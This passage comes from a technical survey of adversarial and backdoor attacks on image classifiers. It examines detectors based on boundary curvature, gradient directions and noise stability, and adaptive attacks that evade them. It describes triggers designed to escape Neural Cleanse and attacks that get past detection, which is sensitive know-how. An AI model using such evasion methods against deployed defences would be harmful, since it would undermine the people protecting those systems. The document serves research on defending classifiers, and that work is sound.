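The distance falls by between 29% and 67%. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a slightly different comparison in the follow-up, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They found that the poisoned model's adversarial image is closer to the triggered image than to the clean model's adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, its distance was between 0.75 and 0.97 from the triggered image and between 1.60 and 2.64 from the clean model's adversarial image. They also report the pull towards the target class for both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

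These distances are weaker evidence than they look, because two images in the same predicted class tend to have similar features just before the final layer, whatever caused the prediction. The poisoned model assigns both the triggered images and a large share of its adversarial images to class $t$. A better control would be adversarial images that a clean model assigns to class $t$, or ordinary photographs of that class.

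Both papers also prove a theorem for a linear model. With $\ell$ poisoned images, $K$ classes and a margin $\tau$ between the classes, the share of the adversarial change $r$ that lies along the trigger is at least

$$\frac{(\sqrt2-1)B}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2B^2 + (B+c)^2}}, \qquad B = \ell\,\|P\|^2, \quad c = \frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}$$

Niu and colleagues conclude that the change is "very similar" to the trigger, but even when $B$ is very large, this bound only reaches 0.38, which allows an angle of 67.5° between the two. A share of 0.38 is still far above chance, since a random change to a CIFAR-10 image would have a share of around 0.02.

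The repair experiments give some indirect support. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on their own adversarial images with the correct labels, reasoning that this would break the link between the trigger and class $t$. On Tiny-ImageNet, the BadNets trigger still worked 99.26% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, but only 1.65% of the time after their method. Wei et al. (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, also repair models with adversarial images, choosing ones that the poisoned and repaired models misclassify in the same way. But a successful repair doesn't prove that the images contained the trigger's features, because training on adversarial images changes a network in many other ways.

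### More classes and fainter triggers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the problem of shared classes by comparing images at every layer of a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. At each layer, the trigger direction is the average change in activations caused by adding the trigger. Removing one such direction from the weights cut the backdoor's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% over 33 models, with almost no loss of accuracy, so the backdoor depends on that direction.

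They then ran five steps of PGD from clean images, with a limit of 8/255, and measured the cosine similarity between the change in activations and the trigger direction. The table shows the models with 10% poisoned data. SSBA adds a faint image-specific pattern, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and TrojanNN uses another patch trigger. An even spread would put about 11% of images in each wrong class on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

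| Trigger | In target class, CIFAR-10 | In target class, CIFAR-100 | Similarity at layer 7, CIFAR-100: images in target class | Similarity at layer 7, CIFAR-100: other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| TrojanNN | 17.8% | 0.7% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Blend | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% | 0.72 | −0.18 |
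| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

On CIFAR-10, every backdoor's target class receives more than an even share of adversarial images, although the effect is weaker than in the earlier study. With 100 classes, the effect mostly disappears. Three of the six target classes receive less than an even share, and for BadNets and WaNet, other classes receive about as many adversarial images as the target class.

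The similarity figures separate the triggers more sharply. For WaNet and BPP, adversarial images that reach the target class move along the trigger direction well before the final layer. For BadNets, by contrast, similarity rises only in the last layers, to 0.29, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute mostly to the shared class. The pixel limit would explain this difference, since PGD can imitate a faint change spread over the whole image but not a bright patch. Even so, landing in the target class doesn't necessarily mean using the trigger's features. On CIFAR-10, 37.6% of the images landed in WaNet's target class, but their average similarity at layer 7 was only 0.21.

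*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes a related point about small triggers. If clean images keep their label under every change of size up to $\epsilon$, a trigger that changes the label must be larger than $\epsilon$, so an attack limited to $\epsilon$ can't reproduce it. The effect therefore requires a model that is already vulnerable to changes of size $\epsilon$ or smaller.

Adversarial attacks that start from triggered images give a more consistent result. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that these images are harder to turn into adversarial examples, and that when the predicted class does change, it tends to return to the true class. In the vision transformers, about 20% to 50% returned. PGD also moved strongly against the trigger direction in the later layers for every kind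 of trigger. The attack apparently has to undo the trigger before it can change the label.

### Triggers designed to leave no trace

Several attackers have designed backdoors to evade Neural Cleanse. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) plants triggers for several target classes and has an anomaly index of 1.65 on CIFAR-10, below the detection threshold of 2. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) varies the trigger's opacity and keeps the index between 0.09 and 1.76 on six image datasets. *BELT* (2023) trains the model to respond less to inexact versions of the trigger, so a search has fewer near-matches to find.

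*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a definition by Goldwasser and colleagues under which a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient computation can tell the poisoned model from a cleanly trained one. Running PGD and counting the predicted classes is efficient, so it couldn't expose such a backdoor. The successes of Neural Cleanse show that ordinary data poisoning doesn't meet this definition.

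### A poisoned model or an adversarial input

The pull towards the trigger could help a defender check a model before using it. The defender attacks the model, counts how many adversarial images land in each class, and becomes suspicious if one class dominates. *Adversarial examples are useful too!* (Borji, 2020) proposed an early version that compares the average adversarial image in each class with that of a reference model. The evidence supports this check when there are few classes, and for some faint triggers when there are many. The check complements Neural Cleanse, which does well on small patches and badly on WaNet. But nobody has shown that a skewed count reliably indicates poisoning on a dataset with 100 classes, where clean classes can dominate too.

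Detecting an adversarial input is a different task, and the evidence for it is poor. Mu and colleagues say they aim to remove backdoors, unlike the trapdoor defence, and they report no detection rate for adversarial images. The counts from the vision transformers suggest that the rate might be low. On the CIFAR-100 models in the table, a detector that flagged every adversarial image classified as the backdoor's target class, and nothing else, would catch 41.5% of attacks for the BPP trigger and at most 7.6% for any other.

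Trapdoors did much better than this in static tests, probably in part because the attacks in those tests aimed at a protected class. The attacks on backdoored models were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as success. An attack aimed at class $t$ would descend the target-label surface, where the planted low region is, and might use the trigger far more often. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Karayalçin and colleagues tested this.

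Two published input filters were built to detect images that contain an attacker's trigger, so their results aren't evidence that they can detect PGD images without one. Wang and colleagues call images with the trigger "adversarial inputs". At a 5% false-positive rate, their filter missed fewer than 1.63% of these in the four BadNets models, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the other two. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) adds a universal perturbation to each incoming image and flags those whose label doesn't change, because a trigger tends to keep the label the same.

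A defender would also need to know the trigger, or a good approximation of it, to look for its features in incoming images. A defender who knew that would do better to remove the backdoor.

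## Testing for a minimum directly, and comparing gradient directions

A model without a trapdoor or a backdoor contains no planted pattern, so a geometric detector must work from the shape of the surface around each incoming image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at this in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, using the curvature of the decision boundary. Later detectors use the loss itself, either testing whether an image lies in a local minimum or comparing the loss's gradients for different classes.

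### How the boundary bends

Suppose the model assigns an image to class $k$, and let $i$ be another class. The boundary between the two is where $F = Z_i - Z_k$ equals zero. At a point on it, the curvature in a direction $v$ along the boundary is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^T H_F\, v}{\|v\|^2\,\|\nabla F\|}$$

where $H_F$ is the Hessian of $F$. The curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image, as the wall of a round tower bends around someone inside. It is negative where the boundary bends away, as the same wall does for someone outside.

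Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small networks, LeNet and NiN. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. In the few where it curved, it bent away from the image more than around it, so the average curvature was negative.

Different images share many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and kept the 200 directions that best summarised them. For LeNet, the part of an adversarial change along these directions was 0.64 times as long as the whole change. The figure was 0.25 for random noise, as expected by chance for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions, and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. The network is therefore most sensitive in roughly the directions in which its boundary curves.

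The preprint *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes the detector in full. An adversarial image that has just crossed the boundary lies on the other side of the same piece of boundary, so the average curvature changes from negative to positive. This distinguishes it from genuine photographs of the second class only because photographs are so sparse in a space of thousands of dimensions that two of them practically never face each other across the same piece of boundary.

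To estimate the average curvature, the detector draws $T$ random unit directions $v_j$ and computes

$$\rho = \frac{1}{LT}\sum_{i \neq k}\sum_{j=1}^{T} v_j^T G_i\, v_j, \qquad G_i = \frac{P H_{F_i} P}{\|\nabla F_i\|}$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and $P$ is a projection that keeps only the part of $v_j$ along the boundary. The detector flags the image if $\rho$ reaches a threshold. It computes everything at the image itself, on the assumption that the boundary is close by, and it needs no adversarial images for training. For a flagged image, it also guesses the original class, by picking the class whose boundary has the largest positive curvature.

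On CIFAR-10, the sign of the curvature correctly identified 97% of clean images and 96% of altered images with LeNet, and 94% and 93% with NiN. (The table with these figures reverses the signs given in the text, perhaps because it subtracts the logits in the opposite order.) On ImageNet, accuracy with the best threshold was above 95% for GoogLeNet. The detector recovered the original label of 92% of altered images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

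All these altered images came from DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack that stops almost exactly on the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the changes by 2 and by 5, detection became less accurate. A doubled change puts the image about as far past the boundary as the original was in front of it, and at that distance the curvature at the image may be a poor indicator of the curvature at the boundary. Any attack that pushes well past the boundary weakens the detector in this way, even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. Fawzi and colleagues therefore recommend combining their detector with others that handle larger changes.

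More recent measurements support the asymmetry the detector uses. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* finds that the average curvature near natural images tends to be negative on normally trained networks, although every boundary point it examined had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. Since adversarial training flattens the boundary, the detector's signal would probably be weaker on an adversarially trained network.

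The same paper disputes the formula for $G_i$. It tests several published formulas on spheres, where every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. Fawzi and colleagues print the projection as $P = I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^T$, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the right answer is 0.1, the curvature computed with this projection was off by about 150,000 on average.

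Dividing the second term by $\|\nabla F\|^2$ corrects nearly all of the error. The paper counts that version as wrong too, but the errors it lists are exactly what one extra curvature of zero would produce. With ten dimensions and a radius of 1, for example, nine curvatures correctly come out as 1 and an extra tenth as 0, so the average error is 0.1. One extra zero hardly changes an average over 3,072 dimensions. The paper also concedes that the earlier work may have computed the right values in practice. The detection rates are unaffected either way, because they don't depend on whether $\rho$ is a true curvature.

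### Does downhill point back?

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, tested for a local minimum directly. If an image $x$ lies at the bottom of a bowl in the predicted-label loss, then from any nearby point $\tilde x$ the downhill direction should point at least partly back towards $x$. They measured this with the cosine

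$$\zeta_x(\tilde x) = \frac{\langle -\nabla_x L(\tilde x, k),\; x - \tilde x\rangle}{\|\nabla_x L(\tilde x, k)\|\;\|x - \tilde x\|}$$

which is 1 if downhill points straight back to $x$, 0 if it points sideways and −1 if it points directly away. For each image they made 1,000 copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and computed $\zeta$ at every copy.

With very little noise on MNIST, the average $\zeta$ was about zero, whether or not the model had classified the image correctly. This result is consistent with the images lying in a relatively wide minimum, as Schwinn and colleagues interpret it, but also with their lying on a slope with a constant gradient. On such a slope, half the noisy copies lie uphill of $x$ and half lie downhill, so the positive and negative values of $\zeta$ cancel. Each value is also small, because a random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular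 to any fixed one.

We would also expect a slope from the way these networks work. Within one linear piece of a two-class ReLU network, the gradient of the predicted-label loss has the same direction everywhere, and only its length changes, depending on the model's confidence. If that gradient isn't zero, the piece has no local minimum in its interior.

As the noise grew, correctly classified MNIST images began to have higher values of $\zeta$ than misclassified ones. The difference was clearest when $\sigma$ was about as large as the attack's limit per pixel, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With still more noise, the values spread evenly around zero again. Noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ moves an MNIST image a Euclidean distance of about 8.4, as far as PGD could move it by changing every pixel by the full limit. At the noise level where it works best, the test therefore measures whether a broad region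 slopes towards the image, and it gives little evidence about a minimum at the image itself.

Schwinn and colleagues abandoned this test for several reasons. It only partly separated the images on MNIST and didn't carry over to CIFAR-10. It also requires computing a gradient for each of the 1,000 copies. They report that an adaptive attack could evade it by moving the image towards a minimum of the predicted-label loss. Such an attack would take little extra work, since targeted PGD already lowers the loss for the class that the model ends up predicting.

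### A theorem that holds in one direction

The test rests on a theorem, according to which $x$ is a local minimum if and only if

$$0 \;\leq\; \liminf_{\tilde x \to x}\, \zeta_x(\tilde x) \;\leq\; \limsup_{\tilde x \to x}\, \zeta_x(\tilde x) \;\leq\; 1$$

The upper limit always holds because no cosine exceeds 1. The lower limit is informative because it means that, close to $x$, the downhill direction points away from $x$ by at most a vanishing amount.

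One half of the theorem, that every local minimum meets this condition, is false. The proof begins with the fact that the loss at $\tilde x$ is at least the loss at $x$. A first-order approximation then gives

$$0 \;\leq\; \frac{L(\tilde x) - L(x)}{\|x - \tilde x\|} = \frac{\langle -\nabla L(\tilde x),\, x - \tilde x\rangle}{\|x - \tilde x\|} + \text{an error that tends to } 0$$

Getting $\zeta$ from the middle expression requires dividing by $\|\nabla L(\tilde x)\|$ as well. The gradient also tends to zero at a minimum, so the error divided by the gradient norm need not vanish.

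A function of one variable shows the problem:

$$f(x) = x^6\big(2 + \sin(1/x)\big), \qquad f(0) = 0$$

The factor in brackets lies between 1 and 3, so $f$ is positive everywhere except at 0, which is therefore a strict minimum. The function is also smooth enough for the theorem, with two continuous derivatives. Its slope is

$$f'(x) = 6x^5\big(2 + \sin(1/x)\big) - x^4\cos(1/x)$$

Near zero the second term is much larger than the first, and it changes sign repeatedly. At $x = 1/(20\pi)$, or about 0.016, the slope is $12x^5 - x^4$, which is negative. The downhill direction there points away from the minimum, so $\zeta = -1$. The same happens at $1/(22\pi)$, $1/(24\pi)$ and so on, arbitrarily close to zero, so this strict minimum fails the test.

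The condition does hold at a minimum where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Close to such a point, the gradient is approximately $H(\tilde x - x)$, and $\zeta$ is at least about the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ divided by the largest. The function above is artificial, but Hessians that aren't positive definite are common in practice. A network's loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and if the curvature is zero in any direction, this argument gives no guarantee.

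The other half of the theorem, that a point meeting the condition is a local minimum, is true, but the published proof is incomplete. It shows that the gradient at $x$ is zero and that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, then concludes that $x$ is a minimum. But $x^3$ satisfies both of these at zero, where it has no minimum. A different argument completes the proof. At the lowest point of the loss on a small sphere around $x$, the gradient has no component along the sphere, so either it is zero or downhill points directly toward or away from $x$. On small enough spheres, the condition rules out downhill pointing away from $x$. The lowest loss on the sphere therefore can't fall as the sphere grows, so no point near $x$ has a lower loss than $x$.

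In practice, though, nobody can check every nearby point, and random samples easily miss important directions. Suppose the loss on an MNIST image curves upwards equally in 783 directions and downwards by the same amount in one, which is the kind of direction an attacker looks for. The image then lies at a saddle point, but $\zeta$ averages 0.997 over random directions, and 1,000 noisy copies would almost certainly all give positive values of $\zeta$.

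### One gradient per class

Schwinn and colleagues concluded that the predicted class's gradient wasn't enough and compared the gradients for all classes. Their method, geometric gradient analysis, computes a map of signs for every class $i$, and then the cosine between each pair of maps:

$$s_i = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, i)\big), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\|s_i\|\,\|s_j\|}$$

If no gradient entry is exactly zero, the cosine depends only on the fraction of pixels where the signs agree. Two maps that have the same sign at 90% of the pixels have a cosine of 0.8.

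On a correctly classified clean image, the maps for the non-predicted classes mostly agree with one another and point the opposite way from the predicted class's map. On adversarial images, the maps for the non-predicted classes agree less. To detect this, Schwinn and colleagues divide the cosines between pairs of maps into those that involve the predicted class and those that don't, which gives groups of 9 and 36 when there are ten classes. They summarise each group by its mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and energy, which gives ten numbers per image. An outlier detector called LODA, trained only on correctly classified clean images, then flags unusual combinations of these numbers.

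The cross-entropy gradient formula given earlier partly explains the pattern on clean inputs. When the model is confident in class $k$, the gradient of the loss for any other class $i$ is roughly $\nabla_x Z_k - \nabla_x Z_i$. All the non-predicted classes share the term $\nabla_x Z_k$, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions.

A simple case shows how much confidence alone can explain. Suppose a model has ten classes, the gradients of the ten logits have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, and we leave out the sign function. If the model is certain of its prediction, the loss gradients for any two non-predicted classes have a cosine of 0.5. If the image instead lies on the boundary between two classes, each with probability 0.5, the average cosine over pairs of non-predicted classes falls to 0.26. An image near the boundary would therefore stand out because the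 model is unsure. But a confidently wrong prediction gives the same 0.5 as a confidently correct one, so if the detector catches PGD images, the logit gradients themselves must differ between clean and adversarial images.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that they do because images like the training data lie along directions specific to each class, and altered images stray from those directions. They don't test this interpretation separately.

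### Results against static attackers

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of fetal heart recordings (ECG) with 42 classes. PGD ran for 70 steps and fooled the models every time. The Brendel and Bethge attack (B&B) searches along the decision boundary, so the model classifies its adversarial inputs with low confidence. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for geometric gradient analysis (GGA) and two other detectors. One flags inputs whose highest class probability is low. The other, based on the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, and it needs adversarial examples for training.

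| Dataset | PGD: low probability | PGD: Mahalanobis | PGD: GGA | B&B: low probability | B&B: Mahalanobis | B&B: GGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 12.4% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 85.9% | 92.6% | 97.5% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 81.9% | 98.5% | 80.7% | 52.1% | 98.1% |
| ECG | 0.5% | not tested | 96.7% | 1.5% | not tested | 75.9% |

As expected, checking the top probability catches almost all boundary attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but almost no PGD images. This suggests that the barely misclassified images used by Fawzi and colleagues might also have been easy to catch without measuring curvature. GGA is the only one of the three that does well on both kinds of attack. Low confidence can't explain its results on PGD, so the gradients contain information about these images that the probabilities don't.

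GGA also flags inputs that no attacker has optimised. On CIFAR-10 it caught 84.5% of the images that the model misclassified after a random rotation, and 84.2% of inputs from outside the training distribution, compared with 88.2% for the Mahalanobis detector on the out-of-distribution inputs. GGA's AUC over all kinds of untrustworthy input ranged from 0.963 to 0.995 across datasets.

The method computes one gradient per class, so it takes more computation when there are many classes. But on CIFAR-100, using only the five most probable classes instead of all 100 lowered the AUC only from 0.980 to 0.977, so most of the gradients are unnecessary.

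### The cosine attack

An adaptive attacker has to fool the model while keeping the cosines similar to those of a clean image. Schwinn and colleagues first tried targeted PGD, reasoning that an image moved towards a minimum of the target-label loss might also have normal-looking cosines. GGA still detected 95.4% of the images on MNIST, 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on CIFAR-100 when the attack used cross-entropy as its loss. An image can evidently have a very low loss on its predicted label and still have unusual gradients for the other classes.

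Their second attack aims at the detector itself. It adds the average cosine between non-predicted classes to PGD's objective, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the misclassification. This lowered the detection rate to about 70%, but the attack fooled the model on only a small share of the 10,000 images in each dataset. The last two columns below combine these figures to give the number of images that fooled the model without being flagged:

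| Dataset | Images that fooled the model, cosine attack | Detection rate, cosine attack | Fooled and undetected, cosine attack | Fooled and undetected, targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 561 | 72.1% | about 157 | about 460 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,354 | 69.7% | about 410 | about 970 |
| CIFAR-100 | 857 | 71.6% | about 243 | about 310 |

On all three datasets, the attack designed to beat the detector got fewer images past the whole system than targeted PGD did, although targeted PGD ignores the cosines. A competent adaptive attack should do at least as well as targeted PGD, because the attacker can always use PGD instead.

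Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the two goals seem hard to combine, because putting more weight on the cosines led to fewer misclassifications and putting less weight on them led to more. But the trade-off could also arise because the attack is hard to optimise. The attack requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change with the image, and in a ReLU network these are zero within each linear piece. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. The detector also compares the signs of gradients, which usually stay the same when a pixel changes slightly, so the exact gradient of its score is zero almost everywhere. They don't explain how the attack handles this, but presumably it uses the gradients without the signs.

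They warn that their attack may suffer from gradient masking for this reason and encourage others to design better attacks. To check for masking, they plotted the average cosine around one MNIST image, along an adversarial direction and a random one. The plot shows a high plateau where the model is right, a lower plateau where it is wrong, and some fluctuation near the boundary. They describe the surface as smooth and therefore usable as an attack objective. But an attack has little slope to follow on a plateau, even a smooth one, and the plot covers only two directions around a single image.

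A fairer test would start from images that already fool the model, then raise the cosines while keeping the wrong label. Until someone runs that test, the 70% is best read as the detection rate against one weak adaptive attack.

### Gradient directions before and after noise

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, compare gradient directions in a different way. They take one small fast-gradient step from an image $I$, using the gradient for class $c$, and record how the output $f$ of a late layer changes:

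$$\Delta f(I, c) = f\big(I + \epsilon_0\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_I L(I, c))\big) - f(I)$$

They do the same for two comparison images. One is the incoming image with a little random noise added. The other is the clean reference photograph of the predicted class whose features are closest to those of the incoming image. The pairwise cosines between the three changes $\Delta f$ give the scores $\alpha$ (incoming and noisy), $\beta$ (incoming and reference) and $\gamma$ (noisy and reference).

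For a clean image, all three should be high. A little noise barely changes which way the step moves the features, and the features of the nearest photograph of the same class should react similarly. If the model classifies an adversarial image of a cat as a dog, the image's features should react differently from those of a real dog photograph, because it was originally a cat image. Noise also tends to change the direction of the adversarial image's step.

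Wu and colleagues compute the scores for the four most probable classes at the last two layers and feed them to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Unlike GGA, this detector needs adversarial images for training. Using more classes improved detection considerably, raising the AUC against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10 from 0.941 with one class to 0.998 with four. Extra rounds of noise made almost no difference, so the detector uses only one.

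The experiments covered five attacks on four networks. When the random forest was trained and tested on the same attack, the AUC averaged 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. When it was trained only on the fast gradient sign method and tested on the other attacks, the AUC for PGD hardly changed, but the AUC for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DenseNet-121 fell from 0.910 to 0.837.

In the adaptive test, PGD raised the classification loss and all the similarity scores together on 1,000 ImageNet images. The AUC fell to 0.641 or 0.625, depending on the attack's learning rate, and the attack fooled the model 53.5% or 60.3% of the time. The attacker could change each pixel by 10% of its range, compared with about 6% in the static tests, which may explain some of the fall. Wu and colleagues point out that a simpler noise-based detector did worse, with an AUC of 0.53. But an AUC of 0.64 isn't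 far above guessing, so the detector offers little protection against an attacker who knows how it works.

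## Stability under noise against distance to the boundary

The detectors in the previous section look for unusual gradients around an image, and an attacker can try to adjust the image until its gradients look normal. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to make this harder by using two tests with conflicting requirements. The model's prediction must survive random noise, but a gradient attack must be able to change it quickly. Clean photographs usually pass both tests. They argue that making an adversarial image more stable under noise also moves it too far from the decision boundary to pass the second test.

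### The two criteria

Let $h(x)$ be the model's list of class probabilities for an image $x$. The first criterion measures how much these probabilities change in total when the detector adds Gaussian noise:

$$\Delta = \|h(x) - h(x+\eta)\|_1, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the noise lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.30 and raises the probability of "cat" from 0.49 to 0.69, then $\Delta$ is 0.4. The noise level $\sigma$ is 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise at these levels hardly changes the model's predictions on clean images.

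For the second criterion, the detector runs PGD on the incoming image and counts the steps. With $x^{(s)}$ for the image after $s$ steps and $C$ for the predicted class, there are two counts:

$$K_t = \min\{s : C(x^{(s)}) = t\}, \qquad K_u = \min\{s : C(x^{(s)}) \neq C(x)\}$$

$K_t$ is the number of steps to a randomly chosen class $t$, and $K_u$ is the number of steps to any other class. On ImageNet, the search for class $t$ uses a step size of 0.005, takes at most 200 steps and changes each pixel value by at most 0.03.

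The detector accepts an image only if $\Delta$, $K_t$ and $K_u$ are all at or below their thresholds. Yu, Hu and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detector wrongly flags a fixed share of clean images, 10% or 20% in most of their tests.

### Near the boundary but stable

An image can be very close to the boundary and still keep its label under noise, because random noise rarely points towards the boundary. In a linear model with two classes, consider an image at distance $d$ from the boundary, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however many pixels there are. The noise changes the label 16% of the time at $d = \sigma$, and only about 0.1% of the time at $d = 3\sigma$.

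For $\sigma = 0.1$, a distance of 0.3 is therefore enough. An ImageNet photograph typically enters a model as 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). If the model's weights are all about the same size, raising or lowering each number by a fifth of one brightness level can move the image 0.3 towards the boundary. The noise moves it by about 39, but almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

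The same stability requires a larger change per pixel in a space with fewer dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the change would be seven times larger. Yu, Hu and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions, since its images lie comparatively far from the boundary and models trained on it tolerate much less noise. They recommend using the detector only where the assumptions hold.

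An attack that stops just past the boundary fails the noise test, because noise often pushes the image back across. Pushing the image further past the boundary makes it more stable but also increases the distance back. Yu, Hu and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 ImageNet images. Against a static attack, $\Delta$ alone separated adversarial images from clean ones perfectly. When the attack also minimised $\Delta$, the two groups began to overlap after about 100 steps, and adversarial images later became more stable than clean ones. But $K_t$ rose as $\Delta$ fell. By step 400, the middle 40% of $K_t$ values for adversarial images hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for clean images.

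This shows that the two criteria conflict, but not that an adversarial image can't meet both. In the linear model, any image a little more than $3\sigma$ from the boundary, on either side, is both stable and easy to push across.

### Reported results

The detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, at a 5% false-positive rate, when static attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03. With a limit of 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion, it caught 89.6% of PGD images and 57.0% of Carlini and Wagner images.

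For the adaptive test, Yu, Hu and colleagues added terms to the attack's loss that reward stability under noise and a short distance to the boundary. The next table gives detection rates on ImageNet for the PGD version of this attack, with a limit of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 20%. The learning rate controls how far the attack moves at each step.

| Test | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.03 | Learning rate 0.1 |
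|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ($\Delta$) | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a random class ($K_t$) | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Steps to any other class ($K_u$) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All three | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

At the lowest learning rate, the attack didn't make its images stable enough, and the noise test caught most of them. At higher rates, the images became stable but ended too far from the boundary. The full detector's worst result was 49.0%, or 26.4% at a 10% false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 37.4% and 18.7%.

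These rates are better than chance, since flagging 20% of all images at random would catch only 20% of the attacks. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simple changes such as blurring, caught almost nothing under the same conditions. But the detector still rejects one clean photograph in five and misses half the attacks, so it has few practical uses. It is also slow, taking about five seconds per clean image.

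Yu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks and don't claim that the detector is impervious. But they call its criteria "mutually exclusive" because the noise term returned to its starting level during the attack while the term for $K_t$ stayed high.

### The 2020 retest

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested this detector and twelve other defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Its attacks on the detector stayed within the limits that Yu, Hu and colleagues had set for the attacker. They reduced the model's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

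Inputs that meet both criteria therefore exist, and attackers can find them for nearly every image. As an image moves from the boundary into the wrong class's region, it becomes more stable under noise and its distance to the boundary grows. At some intermediate distance, it is stable enough to pass the first test and still close enough to the boundary to pass the second. The thresholds have to be loose enough to accept clean images, which vary a lot on all three measurements, and attackers can exploit this looseness.

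The original adaptive attack missed these points because it was hard to optimise. It combined four loss terms, two of which were not differentiable, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the start that the misclassification term would dominate the others. The conflict that Yu, Hu and colleagues saw in their loss curves did hamper that attack, but it didn't show that no such points existed.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the PGD code left out the sign function, both in the attack and in the detector's step count. Without it, steps become tiny when the model is confident, so the step count depends on the model's confidence as well as the distance to the boundary. They think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign function.

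Designers had run adaptive tests on nearly all thirteen defences, whereas in 2017 almost none had done so. All thirteen still turned out weaker than their papers reported, though the retest didn't reduce the robust accuracy of every one to zero. One detector uses a separate adversarially trained network for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to be robust. At a 5% false-positive rate, they lowered the robust accuracy of its two versions from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37% without a detector.

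### Flagging images that flip too easily

Other detectors also count attack steps but use the count in the opposite way. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) flag an image if an attack changes its label unusually quickly. They reason that training moves ordinary images well away from the boundary, while most attacks stop soon after crossing it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Attack as Detection*. They first checked on 100 MNIST images whether adversarial images lie closer to the decision boundary than clean ones, using the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change that flips an image's label. The score averaged 0.0069 for clean images, 0.0031 for images from the fast gradient sign method and 0.0001 for images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Computing one score took about 450 seconds on MNIST and 1,150 on CIFAR-10, so their detector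 instead counts the steps an attack needs to change the label. Single-step attacks don't work here because they take one step on every image.

One version of the detector needs only clean images. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of their step counts, and flags an incoming image with count $K$ if

$$\frac{K - \mu}{s} < h$$

for a negative threshold $h$. If clean images need 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 15, then $h = -2$ flags every image that flips in fewer than 30. Another version compares the count with those of known clean and adversarial images. Either version can combine several attacks, including one that sees only the predicted class.

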